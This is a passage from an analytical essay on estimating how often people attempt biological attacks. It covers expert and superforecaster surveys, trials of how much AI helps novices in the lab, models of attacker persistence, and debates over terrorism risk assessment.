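The omission makes a large difference in Righetti's model. Across all 220 million people, average willingness is about 0.012 per million per year. Multiplying that by the 97,500 people in the capable pool gives a 0.12% yearly chance of an attack. Treating the three groups separately gives 0.77%, more than six times as much, because the biologists are the most capable group and are assumed to be the most willing.

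Dividing people into groups solves only part of the problem, because people also differ within each group. In the model, 13% of the biologists could pass both the laboratory and the operational stages. If the few biologists who want to attack all belong to that 13%, the risk from biologists is nearly eight times the model's figure, and if none of them do, it is zero. Only 0.26% of graduates are capable, so the risk from graduates could be almost 400 times the model's figure, or zero. Righetti accounts for people who succeed in the laboratory being more likely to succeed outside it, but does not formally link skill to willingness, leaving that for future work.

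Using an average chance of success can greatly underestimate the risk if the people who attempt attacks are insiders. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators of the anthrax letters concluded that the person responsible had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and purify the spores. Such a person is more likely to succeed than the average biologist. In the model, a biologist makes an attempt about once every 22 years and succeeds once every 170. If the biologists who try are usually insiders with, say, an 80% chance of success, the number of attempts stays the same, but a successful release happens every 28 years and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 0.8%.

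Insiders may also avoid the obstacles that stop other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats them as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. It recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user. Insiders need not be terrorists. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a 1990s outbreak of the gut bacterium *Shigella* among laboratory workers as a warning about insiders and deliberate misuse.

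Capability and willingness may also be negatively correlated. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes Holden Karnofsky's argument that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. Scientists have careers to lose, and years of training may put off people who are impulsive or violent. Some of the experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model thought technical education made radicalisation less likely, while others thought the opposite. If Karnofsky is right, the biologists' rate of 0.3 per million is too high, and correcting it would remove most of the model's baseline risk. Most of the remaining risk would come from people who want to attack but lack the skill, and that risk would rise quickly if they could acquire the skill.

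## What experts and forecasters predict, and how well

When records and population figures leave the attempt rate uncertain, analysts can survey experts. Such surveys go back more than twenty years, so some of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 experts on weapons and national security to estimate the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world, and 85 replied (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

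| Kind of attack | Median, next five years | Median, next ten years | Average, next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 15% | 31% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 40% | 40% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks has happened since. For chemical weapons, whether this is true depends on what counts as a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities". The survey did not define either term, and insurgents in Iraq and elsewhere have used chemicals as weapons.

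Lugar also put the combined risk of any such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Combining the medians as if the four kinds of attack were independent gives similar figures, 48% and 67%, but Lugar warned against that calculation because the risks are related.

If the median forecast of a 20% chance of a biological attack was right, there was still an 80% chance of ten years without one, so the absence of an attack does not show that the forecast was wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, suggested that the five-year estimates would be valid only if 2010 was a gruesome year, but a forecast of 10% or 25% can be valid without an attack.

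The four forecasts together are a harder test. Lugar's combined figure of 70% implies a 30% chance of a decade with no attack. A sceptic who put the combined risk at 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance. By 2015, someone who had found the survey and the sceptic equally credible in 2005 should have given the survey a 24% chance of being right. If the same rates applied to the following decade, that chance would now be 9%. Having 85 respondents does not make the test stronger, because they were all forecasting the same decade. The lack of attacks rules out only forecasts of 100%, which four respondents gave for a nuclear attack within ten years.

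Even if the survey's forecast turned out to be clearly wrong, we would learn little about the attempt rate. The survey covered successful attacks, so a decade with few or none could mean that few people tried or that many tried and failed.

Other forecasts from the period erred in the same direction. In January 2010 an American commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent repeated its warning that a world-changing bioterrorist attack was highly likely within four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) disagreed, and no such attack came. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, and counts Lugar's survey among the most notorious examples. Several failed warnings suggest exaggeration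 rather than bad luck, even allowing for people's tendency to remember alarming forecasts better than reassuring ones.

The Lugar answers also show signs of guesswork. Booker and colleagues found that 12% of the answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Many of these people probably answered exactly 50%, which can be a way of saying "I don't know". Such answers can badly distort an average. If one person in eight says 50% and everyone else says 1%, the average is 7%. The kind of attack and the length of the forecast explained only 8% of the variation between answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, but the survey did not record their reasoning.

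Lugar said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll. Most later documents that cite it leave out the warning.

A decade later, the American government paused funding for experiments that give influenza viruses new abilities while it weighed the risks and benefits. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out that weighing them required estimating how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security, and called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty".

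### Surveys with superforecasters

Newer surveys have recruited superforecasters as well as experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

Much of the argument about biological weapons was over which past cases to count. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, some forecasters wanted to include attempted attacks, or cases in which a group would have used a biological weapon if it could have obtained one. Most counted only attacks that had done the amount of harm in question, which gave a base rate of zero for terrorists.

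The biological risk experts' final estimate was about a 1% chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.012%, less than one-eightieth of that. Only seven of the biological risk experts completed the final survey, and the institute had recruited some participants through organisations that work on extinction risk. The two groups gave fairly similar answers on specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Their overall estimates may have differed so much because the experts had some other danger in mind, or because the experts' overall estimates were inconsistent with their estimates for specific dangers.

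For a larger study of AI, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then on various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

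| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

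The institute counts an epidemic as human-caused if it starts with a laboratory accident, so the 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk from attackers. Someone could answer 0.3% while believing that nobody will attempt an attack.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast that the risk for 2028 would be about 1.5% if this happened. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 people about a very similar event some months after o3's result, their median forecast was again 0.3%. Perhaps they had decided that a written test matters less than it had seemed, or were counting on safeguards. Either way, the earlier forecast was a poor guide to what informed people would think once AI matched the virologists.

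### Answers on willingness

According to Righetti, the 68 participants in the AI study were also asked what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, with a meaningful intention to kill more than 10,000 people. For science and engineering graduates, Righetti's main text gives a range of 0.01 to 100 per million, while the appendix gives 0.01 to 10 per million, with a central value of 0.1 per million.

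Among 20 million graduates, an annual rate of 0.01 attempts per million means one attempt every five years, and a rate of 100 per million means 2,000 attempts a year. The records discussed earlier make the top of this range very hard to believe. At that rate, there would have been 64,000 attempts over 32 years, but START's database has only 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. Investigators and journalists would have had to miss all but about one in every 5,000 attempts. The bottom of the range implies about six attempts by graduates over the same period, which fits the database without any missing cases.

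For biologists with doctorates, the central answer was about 10 per million, or 1.5 attempts a year among 150,000 people. This is hard to reconcile with the risk of an epidemic that the same participants gave. Suppose 11% of these biologists would succeed in the laboratory, as the survey implied, and the later steps go as they do in Righetti's model. Biologists alone would then cause an epidemic with a probability of about 2% a year, seven times the 0.3% that the median expert gave for all human causes, accidents included. (The 0.3% is for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, not 10,000, but in Righetti's model nearly all epidemics are that large.)

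The participants may have thought success much less likely than Righetti does. They may also have chosen a proportion that sounded tiny without working out how many people it meant. Two answered one in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year by biologists alone. Righetti treats the survey as an upper limit on willingness, which seems right.

Few people can intuitively judge numbers this small. When Righetti later asked reviewers for estimates, the instructions included familiar comparisons: about one American in 60,000 is a neurosurgeon, and the chance of being struck by lightning in a given year is about one in a million. At 10 per million, a biologist would be ten times as likely to start work on an epidemic weapon this year as to be struck by lightning.

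### The review of Righetti's model

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose specialists with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its AI study. The reviewers read a draft of the reasoning and made forecasts, which together were meant to take about five hours. They gave a low and a high estimate for each factor, saw the result the model calculated from these estimates, and then gave a final judgement, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

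The reviewers' median for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by lone attackers was 0.1%, with a 90% interval from 0.01% to 1%. Righetti's was 0.15%, with a similarly wide interval. Both put expected deaths at about 2,000 a year. The reviewers expected AI to raise the risk somewhat less than Righetti did. They put the yearly chance at 0.6% if AI became a good coach for both laboratory work and attack planning, compared with Righetti's 1%.

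This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just read, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The willingness rates suggest this may have happened here. Participants in the AI study, who had not seen Righetti's estimates, estimated a rate for biologists about 30 times higher than Righetti's 0.3 per million. In the review, the superforecasters' range for graduates was only about three times higher than Righetti's, and Righetti reports no notable difference for the specialists.

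The reviewers may also have learned from the draft, since several hours with the evidence ought to change people's minds. Righetti could have separated learning from anchoring by giving half of them a version without the estimates.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For several factors, some reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap. One reviewer thought the experience of covid would put people off biological weapons. Another thought cuts to American science funding might have made radicalisation more likely. One reviewer worried that the step-by-step method would compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

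### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial allowed a much quicker check on forecasters. Four novices completed its core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) with AI models, and five completed them with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

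AI may have helped with the cells. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. Excluding dropouts makes this comparison less reliable, and the difference among all participants was not quite statistically significant.

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

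| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups overestimated how often the novices would succeed, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the most. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% would have meant 12 successes with AI, when there were actually four.

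The virologists' forecasts of how much AI helps look better. Dividing each group's median forecast of the success rate with AI by its median forecast without AI gives 1.3 for the virologists, 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. The virologists' ratio was the closest to the actual one, but all three lie inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is for novices, but the trial was too small to show whether they also overestimated the help from AI.

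The same panel's median estimate, mentioned above, was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the answers were below 0.005% and a quarter were above 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

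Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rates would only about double the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3%.

These answers make sense if about a third of the present risk comes from people whose chance of success would rise by the same factor as the novices'. The other two-thirds would come from accidents, states and skilled attackers, which a tool for novices would hardly affect. Multiplying only the first third by five raises the total risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten raises the total to 1.2%. But the answers would also make sense if novices account for a smaller share of the risk and the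 number of attempts increases, and the survey did not ask about attempts separately.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. After seeing the results, the panel predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because participants in the earlier study made predictions about the virology test that were at least five years too late. AI already helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than it did in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* may understate the gain on one long virology task, because the organisers gave the key scientific paper to participants but not to the AI models.

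Forecasters have therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as halving every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

### How far to trust elicited numbers

The best argument for asking experts is that judgement is unavoidable. An analyst without a survey must still choose a reference class for willingness, and the 2022 tournament showed how much people disagree about that choice. A survey at least records more than one person's judgement. If it asks about each factor separately, it can also show whether people who disagree about the risk disagree about how many attackers will try or how many will succeed.

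The main objection is that forecasters get almost no feedback on rare events, since even decades without an epidemic barely distinguish a low yearly risk from a very low one. Ordinary scoring does not help. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.0002. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, which a forecast of 0% would get without any thought. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and Williams considers it an open question whether their skill carries over to long-term ones.

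Small differences in wording also matter more when the numbers are small. A forecast can change by a large factor depending on whether an epidemic "caused by humans" includes accidents, or whether an attempt means a month of work or just an angry thought. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of the risk converged after people saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Discussion does not necessarily solve these problems, though, because people can converge on a wrong number.

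Elicited estimates deserve more weight when researchers can check them against what happened. Panels on cyberattack can compare their answers with many incidents. For biological attack, researchers could ask about events that are more common than an epidemic, such as how many people will be charged in the next five years with trying to make a pathogen that spreads between people. A forecaster who expects one case a year would give only a 0.7% chance of none in that time, while one who expects a case every ten years would give 61%. Five years would usually be enough to show which forecaster was closer, although both would still have to guess how many attempts the police never find.

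## How attackers choose a weapon and react to difficulty

The difficulty of an attack, real or perceived, affects how many people attempt it. People choose among weapons, give up when the work goes badly, copy attacks they have heard about and avoid targets that look well guarded. Most estimates of the attempt rate, however, treat it as a fixed number.

### Why most attackers choose simple weapons

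Guns, vehicles and explosives are common in terrorism largely because they are easier to obtain and use than the alternatives. Someone with a car can be ready within days and knows roughly what will happen. Making a virus would take months and would probably fail, and no terrorist has managed it. Righetti cites Ackerman and Pinson's finding that people acting alone typically choose simpler plots. Organised groups can be cautious too. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft on 11 September because of its scale and complexity.

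Many terrorists also don't want to kill as many people as possible. They may want to publicize a cause or kill a particular person, and a bombing or an assassination does that better than an epidemic. Only about a quarter of recorded terrorist attacks in Europe, and a tenth of those in the United States, killed anyone. Righetti interprets these figures as a sign of poor planning, but some of the attackers presumably didn't intend to kill.

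A rough calculation supports the idea that few attackers try to maximise deaths. Multiplying Righetti's central figures for success, escalation and deaths gives about 1,300 expected deaths per attempt by a science graduate, far more than a typical bombing causes. Anyone who believed these figures and cared only about expected deaths would choose the virus. Since almost nobody has, attackers either don't believe such figures or want something else, such as a good chance that the attack will work.

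Research on motives supports this. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes a study that compared lone terrorists with people who carried out mass killings at schools and workplaces, and found that most of the differences between them were superficial. Another study found that a perceived grievance was a common theme among lone terrorists, assassins of public figures and school shooters. A grievance usually has a target, such as an employer, a government or a religious group. An attacker can aim a gun or a bomb at that target, but cannot control whom an epidemic infects.

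### Who would want an uncontrollable weapon

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to cause an epidemic, but they disagreed about how few and about what holds the rest back.

Sceptics point out that a contagious virus could kill the attacker's own family and supporters. This may be why al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax. According to research by Parachini and Gunaratna that Righetti cites, covid did not seem to make either group more interested in biological weapons, even though it had shown the world what a virus can do.

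Other experts reply that some people want to kill indiscriminately, including doomsday cults, violent environmentalists and some anti-natalists, who believe that it is wrong to bring people into existence. They name Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent home-made bombs for 17 years, as attackers who might have tried to make a virus if they had had access to modern biology. The novelty of such a weapon might also appeal to someone who wants to shock.

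These examples are weaker than they first appear, because an ideology that could justify an epidemic does not necessarily lead its followers to attempt one. Kaczynski addressed most of his bombs to particular people. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 held anti-natalist views, but he too used explosives against a specific target.

The main question is whether difficulty deters potential attackers or they simply prefer other weapons. If difficulty deters them, a tool that makes the work easier will lead to more attempts. Otherwise, it will mostly help the few who would have tried anyway. The historical record cannot settle this, because both explanations predict very few attempts while the work is hard. Righetti notes that many people cite difficulty as the reason terrorists have not used contagious pathogens, but we would expect this under either explanation,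 because the work is in fact hard.

### How long people keep trying

Most people who start a difficult project do not finish it. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be biological attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Among those who spend at least one month, the share still working after *t* months is:

share remaining = *t*^(−*k*)

Righetti's best guess for *k* is 1, which leaves about 32% of people at three months, 8% at twelve and 4% at twenty-four. The 90% interval for *k* runs from 0.5 to 1.55, which puts the twelve-month share between 2% and about 30%.

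The curve draws on past plots, a survey and some studies of ordinary life. For several of these sources, the table shows the share of people still trying.

| Source | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots with unconventional weapons | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| 14 lone-attacker plots since 2001, mostly with explosives | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
| Survey of biology and biosecurity experts | 50% | 20% | 8% | |
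| Survey of superforecasters | 50% | 25% | 8% | |
| New Year's resolutions | 65% | 49% | 48% | |
| Righetti's curve | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

At three months, Righetti's curve is below every other row, so it may exaggerate how quickly people give up at first. The survey figures in the table come from Righetti's appendix. The main text gives lower figures for the same survey (about 35%, 15% and 5%), which fit the curve better, but it does not explain the difference.

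The data on plots are also poor. Rose Hadshar used public reports to estimate how many months each plot had taken. Many plots ended when police made arrests, so the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in any record, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. Biological attackers may differ from both groups. Righetti cites a study which found that the more autonomous lone attackers planned for longer and sought more destructive weapons.

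If the curve is roughly right, the few people who persist do a disproportionate share of the work. Someone who has worked for one month has a 50% chance of lasting another month, while someone who has worked for a year has a 92% chance. The 8% who last at least a year do about 40% of the group's work over the first two years.

People who keep trying for longer are more likely to succeed. The median respondent in the survey gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti combined the survey's answers on success and persistence, and calculated that people who spend at least six months would account for 85% of graduates' successes, and that those who spend at least a year would account for 63%.

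### Combining time and willingness

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a general model from the same two ingredients to show how an AI developer could estimate the risk from novices who misuse its system. It defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work by someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The model has a success curve, *p*(*t*), which gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt. It also has a distribution, *f*(*t*), of how long people are willing to spend. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success does harm *D*, then:

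expected yearly harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the share of people who will spend each amount of time by their chance of success, then adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt some attack. Half of them stop after one month, and about half of the rest stop at each later stage. The last two columns show what happens if the task takes twice as long, so that four months achieve what two did before.

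| Time the person will spend | People | Chance of success | Expected successes | Chance if twice as slow | Expected successes if twice as slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 months | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 months | 25 | 4% | 1 | 1% | 0.25 |
| 8 months | 25 | 10% | 2.5 | 4% | 1 |
| Total | 200 | | 4 | | 1.25 |

Doubling the time cuts the expected successes by more than two-thirds, even though just as many people try and none of them gives up sooner. The risk also becomes more concentrated, with the 25 most persistent people accounting for 80% of the successes, up from 62.5%. A fixed delay has a similar effect. If a new obstacle delays everyone by four months, only the people who will spend eight months have any chance, and the expected successes fall to one.

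Clymer and colleagues estimate the effect of an AI system by subtracting the harm without it from the harm with it. If safeguards slow the user down, the success curve shifts to the right, as it does with the four-month delay.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. People in the model can give up, but difficulty never stops them from starting. In the example, if a quarter of the 200 people stayed away on learning that the task had become twice as slow, the expected successes would fall further, from 1.25 to 0.94. When a tool makes an attack quicker, the model underestimates successes because it leaves out people who start only because the task now looks feasible. An analyst can allow for this by choosing a high value for *a*, but has to guess how high.

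Since attempts take time, a change in difficulty takes time to affect the risk. Clymer and colleagues simulated an AI system's safeguards suddenly failing. With their example numbers, three months passed before the risk crossed the threshold they had set. The simulation assumes that news of the failure attracts no new attackers.

### The dispute over terrorism risk analysis

Attackers can also respond to what defenders do, and American risk analysts spent several years arguing about how to model this. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that starts with a terrorist's decision to attack, branches at every step, and ends with the casualties. Dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to take each branch, such as choosing a particular target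 or pathogen.

At the department's request, a committee of outside scientists reviewed the assessment. Its report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reported mathematical mistakes, unnecessary complexity and basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. The committee thought the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the problems.

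Five committee members explained the objection in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that experts had estimated terrorists' choices as they would the chance of an earthquake or a reactor failure. They argued that the same method would have made the expected harm from the 11 September attacks look negligible, because it multiplies the small probabilities of each choice. This argument is not very convincing, because an event tree adds up all the plots, and the total need not be small even though any one detailed plot is unlikely. The better objection is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

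In response to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already taken terrorists' goals and decisions into account when they estimated the probabilities. It also said that the committee had found only one real mathematical error, which did not affect the results. DHS had also run a simpler analysis in parallel, which agreed with 75–80% of the main analysis's priorities.

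DHS also criticised the alternatives that the committee preferred, which calculate the terrorists' best course of action. In its view, these models assumed that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, which even the American government could not always predict after years of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* would happen, and there were hardly any.

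This is a strong objection to any model in which terrorists maximise deaths, since such a model would predict far more biological attempts than anyone has recorded. Lone attackers in particular seem to be far from expert planners. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* examined 55 of them and found that most were neither highly lethal nor good at keeping their plans secret. But the objection does not justify assuming fixed probabilities, because even a badly informed attacker may notice a new fence and change plans.

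Barry Ezell and colleagues, one of whom had managed the DHS assessment, defended this kind of analysis in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. They calculated risk by multiplying essentially the same three terms as the basic equation.

Brown and Cox (2011) argued against that position in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. (Gerald Brown had served on the committee, so neither side was neutral.) They imagined a terrorist who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and avoids the two judged most likely, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the two judged least likely, because they may not work. This terrorist never attempts the top-ranked attack, because the experts ranked it first. A terrorist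 who trusted the ranking and always chose the top attack would make that attack the most likely one, even if the experts had picked the order at random.

The ranking can mislead even if it stays secret. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can try attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from each of them to 200,000. An analyst who expects the terrorist to choose B will concentrate on B, because that would save 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both.

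But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the terrorist then uses it. Otherwise the terrorist tries A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting against both now saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The best defence has changed, although the defender's own information about the two attacks is the same as before.

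Brown and Cox also showed that average past success rates can be a poor guide to what happens when attackers change their plans. In a set of made-up records, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so A looks like the greater danger. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and unskilled attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Within each group, B was nearly twice as likely to succeed as A. Better defences against A could therefore push both groups towards the attack that works better for them. The example is contrived, since it does not explain why the skilled attackers so rarely chose B.

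Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work for real assessments. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider information that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

Brown and Cox prove by example that fixed probabilities can lead to bad decisions, but they don't show how often this happens. A fixed rate may be adequate for estimating how many attacks of all kinds will happen next year if little changes, but it is much less suitable for deciding which of two targets to protect or predicting what happens when an attack becomes easier.

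Brown and Cox recommend that defenders consider every set of probabilities consistent with what they know, rather than rely on just one, and then choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. This avoids false precision but can give a lot of weight to very unlikely behaviour.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Adversarial risk analysis* is a compromise between fixed probabilities and the assumption of a perfectly informed enemy. David Banks, a member of the committee and one of Parnell's co-authors, helped to develop it. The defender treats the attacker as someone who makes choices, but is uncertain about what the attacker wants and believes. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

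1. List the possible defences and the attacker's options, including doing nothing.
2. Describe the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs about each option as ranges of possible values.
3. Draw one set of values at random, and work out which option an attacker with those values would choose against each defence.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an option is its probability under that defence.
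5. Choose the defence with the lowest expected harm.

The attack probabilities are now outputs, as the committee wanted, and they change with the defence.

Suppose attackers make seven attempts a year on a station, where half succeed, and three on a stadium, where 40% succeed. The authorities can either guard the station heavily, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%, or guard both places lightly, which cuts it to 30% at the station and 25% at the stadium.

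| Defence and response | Attempts at the station | Attempts at the stadium | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 7 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Heavy guard at the station, nobody moves | 7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Heavy guard at the station, five attackers move | 2 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Light guard at both, nobody moves | 7 | 3 | 2.9 |

An analyst who assumes that attackers won't change their plans will recommend the heavy guard. It is the better choice only if no more than three of the seven attackers would move to the stadium. If five would move, light protection at both places is better. If those five gave up instead, the heavy guard would work even better, with only 1.4 expected successes.

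The method still requires someone to judge how many attackers would move, give up or fail to notice the guards, and the lack of data on terrorists' beliefs that DHS complained about is just as much of a problem here. But other people can see these assumptions and challenge them, whereas in an event tree they are hidden inside an expert's estimate of how likely terrorists are to choose the station.

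### Evidence on substitution and copycats

The clearest evidence that attackers substitute one weapon for another comes from people who abandoned a difficult weapon for an easier one. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin, and the plotters in 12 of the 32 abandoned plots in START's database (38%) went on to plan a conventional attack. That share may be too high, because plotters who switched are probably more likely to attract attention than those who stopped. It could instead be too low if many bombers first looked into other weapons unnoticed.

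Switching to a less destructive weapon is less worrying than moving an attack from the station to the stadium. Those two targets are about equally attractive and perhaps equally deadly, so the move does little to reduce harm. Someone who gives up on a virus and builds a bomb is still dangerous, but cannot kill millions of people. Barriers to the most destructive weapons can therefore reduce catastrophic risk even if they don't reduce the total number of attacks. Removing such a barrier could likewise raise catastrophic risk without creating any new terrorists, if people who would have used a bomb choose a virus instead.

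The evidence on copycats mostly concerns other kinds of violence. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, but gives no effect sizes and does not include imitation in the model. Jihadist attacks in the West are closer to the subject, and people inspired by the movement but not connected to a group carried out about half of those in the 2010s. Some were probably imitating earlier attackers. Others may have been responding to the same wars and propaganda, which would make attacks cluster even without imitation.

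There is no reliable estimate of how media coverage affects the number of attempted biological attacks. Righetti suggests that heavy coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several attempts at once. Attempts would then come in bursts, as earthquakes do in self-exciting models. Covid is some evidence against this, since it received more coverage than any future discovery is likely to, with no apparent effect on organised groups such as al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Lone attackers may react differently.

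Difficulty should also limit imitation. If a news story led 100 people to spend a month trying to make a virus, Righetti's curve implies that about eight would still be working on it a year later. Copying a shooting takes much less time, so many fewer people would drop out before they could attack.

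## Cyberattacks, where attempts are frequent

Some kinds of cyberattack are common enough for analysts to notice when the rate changes. If a country records 1,000 successful attacks of one kind in a year, the Poisson model gives a standard deviation of about 32, so a rise to 1,200 the next year is very unlikely to be chance. Actual counts vary somewhat more than the model predicts, because a newly discovered software flaw can let one group attack many victims in the same week. For biological attacks, a 20% change in the attempt rate could go unnoticed for decades.

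Cybercriminals also attack repeatedly. A ransomware group, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, may attack several firms a week, so a model of cybercrime has to separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. Cybercriminals are largely motivated by money, so an analyst can estimate from wages, running costs and typical ransoms whether another attack would be profitable. The analyst has no comparable way to estimate whether someone will want to start an epidemic.

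### What the counts measure

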